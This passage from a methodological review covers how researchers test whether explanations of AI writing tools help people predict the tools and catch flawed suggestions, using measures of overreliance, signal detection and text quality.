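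The verdict stayed positive after "bothers" replaced "sucks". LIME's explanation of the original text had given negative weight to "sucks" and positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which were still there. A prototype, another kind of explanation, showed the example that the model treated as most similar. With these two kinds of explanation, five of six answers were correct, compared with three of six without them.

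In another item, the verdict switched from positive to negative after three changes, one of which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". One explanation was only that the word "bittersweet" made a positive verdict likely, so it no longer applied once that word was gone. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. The student would face the same difficulty if she knew which words had led to "purpose" but not how their replacements would affect the model's output.

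The test must not reuse an edit whose effect the tool has already shown, such as one that changes the label to "background". About half of the edits should leave the output unchanged, as in Hase and Bansal's test, or people could do well by always predicting a change. Edits should also be realistic. Hase and Bansal generated theirs automatically, and they admit that no real reviewer would write some of the edited text.

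Researchers can also ask people to make the edit themselves. The student would rewrite her sentence until she thought the tool would call it "background", then submit it once. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a task like this, but Hase and Bansal chose predictions because they are easier to collect and score. Editing is closer to what writers do, and it may be a more sensitive test than prediction. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which an editing task revealed differences between explanations when forward simulation had not. A writer could still succeed by pasting in a standard opening for background sentences, so researchers would need to vary the target label.

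In 2020, Hase and Bansal found that explanations did little to help people with either kind of prediction. For the film reviews, none of the five methods clearly improved accuracy. The changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on the income data (p = 0.014), and prototypes raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). But they reported 20 such comparisons, and we would expect about one to fall below 0.05 by chance.

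The models were small classifiers and the participants had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's assistants or their users. Hase and Bansal's precautions are still useful, but studies of writing tools rarely take them.

### Choosing the better model from its explanations

A person who understands explanations should be able to use them to tell a good model from a bad one. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people who had done no research on explainable AI. Three image classifiers, with accuracies of 57%, 72% and 84%, had given the same labels to five pictures. Participants saw which parts of each picture had influenced each model, and tried to pick the model that would do best on new pictures.

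One group then spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation alone. The other two groups could question a chatbot about it, either a general one or a version trained for the job. Everyone then repeated the test and rated their understanding again from 1 to 7. Averaged over the four methods of feature attribution in the study, these were the results:

| | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rating before | Self-rating after |
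|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| General chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Specially trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The people with the trained chatbot learned something, and their ratings rose along with their scores.

The researchers had deliberately picked pictures for which the more accurate models had the more reasonable explanations. This makes sense for testing whether people can read an explanation that contains useful information, but it can't show how often explanations do. In practice, the explanation for a good model may highlight something odd, and the explanation for a poor one may happen to highlight the right thing.

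For the abstract tool, a writer might prefer a model that highlights "in this paper, we examine" to one that highlights "conversational" and "xai". Her preference would be a reasonable basis for choosing a tool, but it wouldn't show that she could predict any of its labels. The test would work less well with written reasons, since a weak model might produce the most convincing ones.

### When people think they understand

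When we compare the feature attribution methods in Zhang and colleagues' study with each other, people's ratings of their own understanding favour the wrong one. Before anyone got help, the 15 people who saw explanations from a method called Grad-CAM chose correctly 79% of the time and rated their understanding at 4.0. The 15 who saw LIME's explanations rated their understanding at 4.3 but chose correctly only 36% of the time, barely better than chance.

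Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better on edited cases when they had rated the explanation highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest relationship is still possible, but ratings this weakly related to performance are a poor way to choose between explanations.

Understanding can also improve without people noticing. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their test results but did not significantly improve their ratings of their own understanding.

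One reason ratings run too high is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding of everyday devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. They observed 40 people in one study and recruited 107 online workers for another. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

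Chromik and colleagues list several possible causes, two of which fit writing tools well. People who can name the parts of a system often assume that they know how the parts work together. The student may assume this about the five labels and the six highlighted words. People also generalize from a few cases and don't notice the exceptions until they have to apply the rule. She might believe that "examine" always means "purpose" until a test includes "Earlier studies examine".

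However, a fall in ratings after a test doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were too high. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. So a hard test may simply make people more modest. Researchers could check this by also asking writers to rate their knowledge of something the test didn't cover, such as how a search engine ranks pages.

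*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* also found that explaining one device lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others. But general modesty alone does not explain the drop, because its size for each item was related to how far people had overestimated their ability to explain that item. People did not overestimate their understanding of common procedures. If this holds for writing tools, a writer's rating of how well she can use the tool may be more reliable than her rating of how well she knows how it works.

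### Why researchers should still ask

Despite these problems, self-ratings measure things that tests miss. A writer decides whether to open an explanation, and whether to keep using the tool, partly based on how well she thinks she understands it. Only she can report that an explanation was exhausting to read. If she scores well but says she doesn't understand, the test may have left out what she wanted to know, such as why the label matters for her readers.

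To measure overconfidence, researchers also have to ask people how well they think they did. Two groups of writers might both predict 13 labels correctly, while one group thinks it got 12 right and the other thinks it got 18. The second group is probably in more danger of following bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not to replace them, and Rong and colleagues also advise collecting both.

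Researchers could usually improve writers' ratings of their own understanding by asking a more specific question. "How many of these 20 labels did you predict correctly?" is much clearer than "Do you understand the model?", and researchers can compare the answer directly with the score. It also helps to ask for an estimate both before and after the test, since writers may not know how hard prediction is until they try it.

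### Assistants with no fixed labels

Many writers use a general assistant that doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels and may answer the same request differently each time. They can't predict its exact words, and they can use it well without a structural mental model, so Buschmeier and colleagues' idea of enabledness is more useful here. Enabledness includes knowing how to get a paragraph shortened without losing a claim, or when to check a reference.

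Researchers can still score predictions about particular features of the output. They might ask a writer:

- If you ask for general feedback on this abstract, will the assistant mention the missing background?
- Which of these two openings will it rate higher?
- If you ask it to shorten this paragraph, will it keep the word "may" in the main claim?
- If you submit the same draft in a new conversation, will it name the same main weakness?

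The question about the two openings is a version of relative simulation, in which people predict which of several inputs will get the highest score. The other questions need a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes, because two raters could easily disagree about whether "set the scene more" refers to missing background.

Because the output varies, researchers should send each request many times. Suppose, in another invented case, that the assistant mentions the missing background in 14 of 20 runs. A writer who predicts "yes" will be right only 70% of the time, however well she knows the assistant. It would be fairer to ask her for a probability and use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²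 = 0.21, the best possible result here. An overconfident forecast of 100% scores 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

Assistants often give sensible advice, so a good editor will predict much of it without knowing the assistant. The most informative test drafts are those on which the assistant does something unexpected, such as praising a weak argument. Researchers also need to record the model version and settings, because an update could make a writer's correct beliefs out of date.

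So far, researchers have mostly studied simpler outputs. *ALMANACS* uses yes-or-no questions because even those answers proved hard to explain, and Mayne and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions to test newer models. Testing predictions about feedback on prose would be a reasonable next step.

### Predicting the tool and working with it

People have to study the explanations in a prediction test, but they can ignore them in ordinary use. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in two experiments with the same meals and nearly the same explanations. In one, 183 people predicted the AI system's decision. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them were shown the system's recommendations with explanations. The explanations were either pictures of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the system had recognised.

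| | Predicting the system | Making their own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the pictures to the list | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the system more with pictures | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong, with pictures | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong, with the list | 41% | 48% |

Neither the prediction scores nor people's preferences indicated that the pictures would help people notice the system's mistakes. Those who made their own decisions mostly preferred the list, although they caught fewer mistakes with it.

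The two experiments used different participants and paid them different amounts ($2 and $5), which could explain part of the contrast in results. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Judging meals is very different from revising an abstract, but a writer with a deadline has at least as much reason to skip an explanation as the participants did.

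The researchers also asked 11 people, mainly graduate students, to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight of them preferred the pictures, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made them engage more with the explanations. If so, think-aloud studies of writing tools probably overestimate how closely writers will read an explanation when they work alone.

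## Planting faulty suggestions to see what writers accept

Researchers can test whether writers notice bad advice by mixing flawed suggestions with sound ones, not telling the writer which are which, and recording which ones she accepts. The student with the abstract might see a sound suggestion to say what earlier studies left open, and a flawed one to claim that nobody has studied the topic, even though her references include two papers on it. If explanations help her judge the tool's advice, she should accept more of the sound suggestions, fewer of the flawed ones, or both.

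This design works even when an abstract has no single correct revision. The researchers know that a certain suggestion would make the abstract worse because they put the fault there, so they don't need to know what the best version is.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. For writing suggestions, the first two measures below are the most useful:

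| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | Flawed suggestions accepted ÷ flawed suggestions shown |
| Underreliance | Sound suggestions rejected ÷ sound suggestions shown |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice |

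If a writer accepts three of ten flawed suggestions and rejects two of ten sound ones, her overreliance is 30% and her underreliance is 20%. A writer who isn't judging the suggestions at all might accept everything, which gives 100% overreliance and 0% underreliance, or reject everything, which gives the reverse.

Researchers therefore need to measure the rates of both overreliance and underreliance, but of the 22 experiments, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by staff of an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, points out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards people for being suspicious, and recommends including statements that are surprising but true.

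The two relative measures come from He and colleagues' loan study, in which people answered both before and after seeing the advice. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed someone's mind. Acceptance alone doesn't show this, because a person who accepts correct advice may already have agreed with it. Writers rarely have a first answer to compare with, but before showing any suggestions, researchers could ask them to mark the sentences they would change.

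Underreliance is harder to measure in writing than overreliance, because a writer may have good reasons of her own to reject a sound suggestion, whereas accepting a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a mistake for any writer.

### Separating good judgement from caution

An explanation can change which suggestions a writer accepts, or simply how many. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. For writing suggestions, the formulas are:

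d′ = z(share of sound suggestions accepted) − z(share of flawed suggestions accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound accepted) + z(share of flawed accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the writer can't tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, and a higher value means she can tell them apart better. The value of c measures how cautious she is, and is negative if she tends to accept suggestions and positive if she tends to reject them.

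In an invented example, writers accept 80% of sound suggestions and 30% of flawed ones. When the researchers add a reason to every suggestion, the figures rise to 90% and 46%. If they had tested only sound suggestions, the researchers would have concluded that the reasons helped. But d′ is about 1.4 both times, so the writers are no better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Meanwhile, c falls from −0.16 to −0.59, which means the writers are more willing to accept suggestions of either kind.

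Researchers have begun to compare explanations in this way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used both formulas in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported it. Some got only the AI's recommendation, and others were also given an explanation and told how uncertain the AI was.

### Cover letters with errors added on purpose

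In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test whether people who understand a writing tool are better at catching its mistakes. They recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. In the lab, each participant had 15 minutes, plus five more on request, to write a cover letter for a customer service job at a fictional company.

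Whenever a participant pressed Tab, the tool showed up to five continuations of the letter, written by a version of GPT-3.5. Participants could insert one or ignore them all, and they could type instructions to steer later suggestions. Before showing the suggestions, the tool sent the model a second request to rewrite two of the five so that each contained one grammar or spelling mistake. The researchers chose this kind of error because people can easily fix it and rarely disagree about it.

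Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the tool works, including how it filters the language model's suggestions and how the draft and the instructions affect them. The shorter video was meant to give people a functional mental model, and the longer one a structural model. The extra material explained the system as a whole, and neither group got reasons for individual suggestions.

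Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to steer the tool more, accept fewer flawed suggestions and write better letters. That group did learn more from its video, averaging 6.1 correct answers on a seven-question quiz, compared with 5.2 for the functional group (p = 0.002). Most of the difference came from two questions whose answers don't help a writer spot a wrong verb. In the structural group, 79% knew that the tool filters suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the functional group, and 67% knew that the writer's instructions go to the same language model as the draft, compared with 25%.

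| | Functional group | Structural group |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% |
| Text deleted soon after accepting, relative to all accepted text | 17% | 18% |
| Share of the letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% |
| Rated relevance to the job (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Rated flow and clarity (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.96 |
| Rated tone and style (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 15% | 23% |
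| Planted errors accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The groups did not differ significantly in any of the first six rows, or in how often they asked for suggestions or gave instructions. The structural group's instructions were somewhat more detailed, but a few cases accounted for the difference.

Surprisingly, the grammar checker Grammarly suggested more corrections per word in the structural group's finished letters than in the functional group's, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. It suggested about five corrections per 300 words for the functional group and, if scores varied about as much in both groups, about seven for the structural group.

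Both groups still chose carefully. Two in five suggestions contained a planted error, so people picking at random would have had errors in 40% of the suggestions they accepted. Going by the group averages, writers in the functional group were about 3.9 times as likely to accept a given sound suggestion as a given flawed one, and writers in the structural group were about 2.3 times as likely.

### Did knowing more make writers careless?

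Rismani and colleagues report a significant difference in corrections, based on a one-sided test. But they had predicted fewer errors in the structural group, and a one-sided test of that prediction would give a p-value of about 0.99. They must have tested for a difference in the opposite direction, which researchers should do only if they chose that direction in advance. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.025, based on the reported t-value of −2.316 with 46 degrees of freedom.

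The p-value is below 0.05, but the number of corrections was one of four measures of the letters' quality, along with relevance, flow and tone. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction to their five survey measures. If they had done the same for these four measures, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and the result would not have been significant. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations.

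The pilot study found the opposite. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. Eight people are too few to contradict the main study, but the reversal is a reason not to base a theory on either result. The researchers also used the size of the pilot's difference to decide how many people to recruit, though eight people are too few to estimate it reliably.

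Another problem is that the functional group had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). Rismani and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But even a chance imbalance could affect the results, because native speakers may find it easier to notice a wrong preposition or verb ending.

The researchers did adjust for native language when they analysed accepted errors. They emphasise that language had no significant effect, but in the same analysis the videos had no significant effect either. The p-value for the videos was 0.073 for accepted errors per word and 0.132 for the share of accepted suggestions with errors. Without language, and with a different test, the p-values had been 0.015 and 0.084. The researchers report no such adjustment for the corrections in the finished letters, where it may matter even more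 because participants typed about 60% of each letter themselves, so some of those errors were probably their own.

The analysis of accepted errors was also exploratory. The researchers ran it to find out why the structural group's letters needed more corrections, and they didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. They also counted a flawed suggestion as accepted even if the writer then fixed it, which one participant remembered doing once or twice.

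Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have led to overtrust. People who felt they understood the tool may have taken this as a sign that it was competent, and so checked its suggestions less. The structural group did rate the tool easier to use, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.88, though this difference didn't meet the researchers' corrected threshold. But a tool can be easy to use without being reliable, and the survey had no question about trust. The closest question was whether the suggestions were free of errors. The structural group averaged 2.13 and the functional group 1.71, so neither group thought they were, and the difference wasn't significant. In the interviews, all participants said they had noticed errors.

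The length of the video is an equally plausible cause, because people who have just watched nine minutes of slides may be more tired when they start to write. On the quiz, five of the 24 people in the structural group failed to reject the statement that the tool did not rely on AI, while everyone in the functional group rejected it. The researchers think those five misread the question, partly because of the longer video. If so, they may have read the suggestions less carefully too.

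Apart from any general overtrust, the video could have misled people about the tool's filter. It told them that the tool filters its suggestions. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but someone could easily assume that it removed mistakes too. The video's listed topics also leave out the step that added the errors, so the structural group knew more about the tool in general but not about the fault that mattered here.

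Rismani and colleagues offer another possibility, that the structural group paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their grammar. That could be a sensible choice for writers with 15 minutes to finish a letter.

These explanations would be easier to separate if the functional group had watched five extra minutes on an unrelated topic, such as the history of word processors, and if the researchers had divided native speakers evenly between the groups. They could also check whether each planted error remained in the final letter. The study is weak evidence that understanding a tool makes writers careless, but better evidence that a short lesson on how a tool works doesn't make them much more careful. For the share of accepted suggestions with errors, the results are consistent with anything from no difference to about 16 percentage points more in the structural group,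 so a large benefit from the lesson looks unlikely.

### Asking the writer for reasons

Instead of giving writers more information, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked them to give reasons for their own decisions. The experiment took place in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four flawed:

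| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A relevant theory that supports the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with made-up references |
| Data | Useful details about collecting the data | An irrelevant extra source of data |
| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the analysis | An illogical interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | A structure that leaves the hypothesis until after a long background |

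One of the researchers checked the 152 suggestions for 19 students and found that 147 were sound or faulty as planned. The other five were meant to be sound but were not, so a few students were right to reject them.

Students saw all eight suggestions together, with a note that AI can make mistakes. The main comparison was between 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

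| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Gap between sound and flawed | 16 points | 45 points |
| d′ (telling sound from flawed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| c (caution) | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The group that had to give reasons accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions. Their estimated odds of accepting one were 1.49 times as high, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The change in the gap between acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions was significant (p < 0.001).

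The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages. They suggest that students who wrote reasons became a little more cautious and much better at telling sound suggestions from faulty ones. If these students had only become more cautious, they would also have accepted fewer sound suggestions.

Part of the improvement came from students who would otherwise have accepted everything. In the group without written reasons, students who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds to decide on them, while the others took about two minutes. Among students who didn't accept all eight, those without written reasons still accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 30% for those with reasons. By this estimate, the drop in the number of students who accepted everything accounts for only about eight of the 24 percentage points.

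Making students decide on each suggestion separately did little by itself to stop them from accepting everything. A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, reject them all, or choose only some, and 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who decided one suggestion at a time. A technical fault prevented students who wanted only some from selecting several, so the researchers could use this group only for this comparison.

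In this experiment, the writers gave the explanations, not the AI, so it isn't evidence that a tool's explanations help people judge its suggestions. The AI seems to have given some reasons for its suggestions in both groups, because several students who accepted the poor structure repeated its claims that the structure would improve the flow or readability. They may have found it easier to use the AI's reason than to think of their own.

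Many of the students' reasons were shallow. For flawed suggestions they accepted, they often wrote only a few words, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students relied on a general rule, such as that more sources make an argument stronger, without asking whether these sources did. One student wrote "extra evidence always nice" about a theory the AI had made up.

Students often rejected the invented theory for reasons other than its being false. They most often said that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of the 24 who said so gave no other reason. Only 14 of the 64 students noticed a factual problem with the theory or its references, or at least doubted that they were true. The others might well have accepted an invented theory that agreed with them. Students did better with the illogical interpretation of results, where 22 identified the faulty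 logic.

It is unclear why students who were asked for reasons made so much better decisions when the reasons they gave were so thin. They may have thought harder than their notes suggest, or being asked for a reason may have made them suspect that something was wrong. Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of time and effort. They suggest adding a group that writes something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

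They also argue that suspicion alone can't explain the results, because students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. This rules out a general reluctance to accept advice, but suspicion might also make students read more closely and so reject the faulty suggestions. That may not matter to a teacher, whose aim is closer reading, but it matters to a researcher, because a warning that some suggestions are wrong might work as well as eight written reasons and take much less effort.

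Written reasons may help some students more than others. Those who recognised the invented theory often knew the subject already. Tao and colleagues worry that the method could widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest, but the activity was anonymous and they did not measure students' earlier knowledge. A tool that explained why a source was relevant might help less prepared students, if its reasons were sound.

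### When the AI gives the reasons

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, directly tested how an AI's reasons affect people's reliance on its right and wrong answers, although with factual questions instead of writing. The 308 participants each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time.

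For each question, Theta gave a one-sentence answer, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which were paragraphs of supporting facts, closer to writing rationales than to model explanations. The researchers had asked it to argue for the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another, so the wrong answers were planted too.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
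|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11 percentage points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues found no clear evidence that these increases differed. Showing sources without an explanation worked better, because people agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

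When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. This means we can't use the table to estimate how often AI misleads people in everyday life, and the comparison between columns is more useful.

People also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The student with the abstract would have the same problem if a tool's explanations were as convincing for bad edits as for good ones.

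An explanation can still reveal a mistake if the reader can check it. In the Brazil question, Theta's wrong answer came with population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People still agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

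Sources also gave people a way to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

Other recent experiments found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the paper cautions against taking this as evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more likely than feature-based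 ones to switch to correct advice, but less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The loan study by He and colleagues, which used chats and a dashboard, had a similar problem.

In signal detection terms, explanations in these studies mostly made people less cautious, with little sign of making them more discerning. Asking people to write their own reasons had the opposite effect in Tao and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but researchers could compare the two approaches in one experiment by giving some students the AI's reasons, asking others to write their own, and having a third group do both. If students put less effort into finding their own reasons when they see the AI's, the third group might do worse than the group that only writes reasons.

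An explanation can also be wrong when the suggestion is right. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that treats the two kinds of error separately, and the distinction would also suit writing tools. A tool might correctly change "depends of" to "depends on" but give a false rule for it. The writer's text would improve, but she would then apply the false rule in her next essay. To detect this, researchers would have to plant faulty explanations as well as faulty suggestions.

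### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Current writing assistants rarely make errors like those in the cover letters, such as misspelled words and wrong verb forms. They are more likely to write fluent sentences that go beyond the evidence or leave an important condition out of a summary. A writer who catches every spelling mistake may miss all of these. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other kinds of writing support.

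The flaws in Tao and colleagues' experiment are closer to real ones. They include invented references, advice that ignores the writer's task and reasoning that doesn't follow, all known problems of language models. But the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to produce these flaws, and deliberate flaws may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. Models tend to make accidental mistakes on difficult points, where the writer is also more likely to be unsure, while planted mistakes can turn up anywhere, including where any careful reader would notice them.

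Newer models may refuse to write the faulty suggestions this method needs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a current commercial model refused in all five trials when told to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials. The study now has the model write an honest draft and uses a program to insert the errors afterwards. It bases these errors on two types that earlier studies found to be common in AI summaries: claims that the source does not support and omissions of relevant content.

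The same team found that the model itself corrected every planted error in all 15 runs, across two sets of trials, when it received the faulty draft and the source. A writer at home could paste a suspicious suggestion into a second assistant, so an experiment that forbids this measures her own judgement but not necessarily how many errors would reach her final text. The check also requires the source, and students with an invented reference would first need to find out that no source exists.

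Planted errors are also far too common to be realistic. Rismani and colleagues put them in 40% of suggestions, and Tao and colleagues put them in 50%, a rate they say is well above that of current models. Both teams used high rates to get enough flawed suggestions to study. If only 5% of the suggestions in Tao and colleagues' study had been flawed, the 64 students who wrote reasons would have seen about 26 flawed suggestions between them, instead of 256.

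The error rate matters because it affects how suspicious a writer ought to be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for this. In terms of writing suggestions, a writer should reject a suggestion if what she notices about it is at least this many times as likely in a flawed suggestion as in a sound one:

threshold = (share of sound suggestions ÷ share of flawed suggestions) × (stakes for a sound suggestion ÷ stakes for a flawed one)

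The stakes for each kind of suggestion, flawed or sound, are the benefit of judging it correctly plus the harm of judging it wrongly. If half of the suggestions are flawed and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 1, so the writer should reject any suggestion that looks more like a flawed one than a sound one. If only one in ten is flawed, the threshold rises to 9, and she should accept most suggestions that look slightly odd. If missing a flaw also matters nine times as much as rejecting a sound suggestion, as it might with a false claim in a job application, the threshold returns to 1.

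Students who brought habits from everyday tools to Tao and colleagues' activity would therefore have looked too trusting, even if those habits usually served them well. Writing reasons would also help less in everyday use. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 suggestions are flawed and students accept flawed ones at the same rates as in the experiment. They would accept 6.5 flawed suggestions without writing reasons and 4.1 with written reasons, so they would write 100 reasons to avoid 2.4 flawed suggestions. This might be worthwhile for a grant application but not for an email. People may also pay less attention when errors are rare, so the rates could change.

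Researchers can avoid these problems by waiting for real mistakes. Kim and colleagues did this in a think-aloud study before their experiment with Theta. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. These mistakes were too few to compare different kinds of explanation, and today's models would make even fewer.

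As a compromise, researchers could collect real mistakes from current assistants and show each one to many writers, together with sound suggestions from the same assistant. The errors would be realistic, and the researchers would still know which suggestions were wrong. However, the error rate would still be artificial unless each writer saw many more suggestions, perhaps over several weeks of ordinary work.

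## Judging whether the text improved

Accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones should lead to a better text. To check whether it did, researchers compare the first draft with the revised one, usually with one or more of five measures. Each can show an improvement where a reader would see none:

| Measure | What it records | A revision that improves the result but not the text |
|---|---|---|
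| Edit distance | How much of the text changed | Replacing "examine" with "investigate" and "show" with "demonstrate" throughout |
| Grammar count | Errors per 100 words | Adding three simple, correct sentences that repeat the introduction |
| The tool's own score | How well the text fits the tool's model or rules | Inserting a stock phrase that the tool labels "background" |
| Rubric ratings by people | Quality on a list of criteria | Padding a short essay with another example of the same point |
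| LLM judge | The same criteria, applied by a language model | Accepting a smooth AI paraphrase of a sentence that was already clear |

### How the measures work

Fifty edits would transform a sentence but hardly touch a long report, so researchers often normalize edit distance:

normalized edit distance = number of edits ÷ length of the longer text

The result runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for a complete rewrite. Changing "The results was good" to "The results were good" takes one edit if we count whole words, which gives 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If we count characters, it takes three edits, which gives 3 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.14. Some researchers divide by the length of the original instead, so a figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

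Researchers usually adjust grammar counts for length too. Six errors in 200 words is a rate of 3 per 100, and a writer can cut this to 2 by adding 100 correct words without fixing anything. She could also lower the rate by deleting a difficult sentence, even if it contained her best idea. The cover letters in Rismani and colleagues' experiment differed in grammar corrections but not in rated quality.

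The weakness of a tool's own score is familiar from ConvXAI, whose built-in scores rose while a professional editor saw no gain in quality.

Human ratings come closest to measuring what most writers want, but raters can be biased too. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human raters often gave longer essays higher scores. Longer essays may deserve higher scores because they tend to contain more evidence, but hurried raters could also be rewarding length itself.

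A rubric combines the ratings into one number. Bai and colleagues used four criteria to score essays revised with iRULER, each with levels from 1 to 4:

score = (30 × content + 20 × organisation + 20 × vocabulary + 30 × language use) ÷ 4

An essay rated level 3 on every criterion scores 75. The top level for vocabulary requires a "sophisticated range", so a writer can raise the score to 80 by replacing enough plain words with rarer ones, even if this makes the essay harder to read.

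An LLM judge can apply the same rubric to thousands of texts for very little money, but it may give higher scores to the kind of prose that AI tools produce. One iRULER user worried that the system would generate "longer and longer texts, but there's no content that's being added". Some of the revised essays that Bai and colleagues later checked had grown from about 200 words to as many as 310.

### Circular scoring

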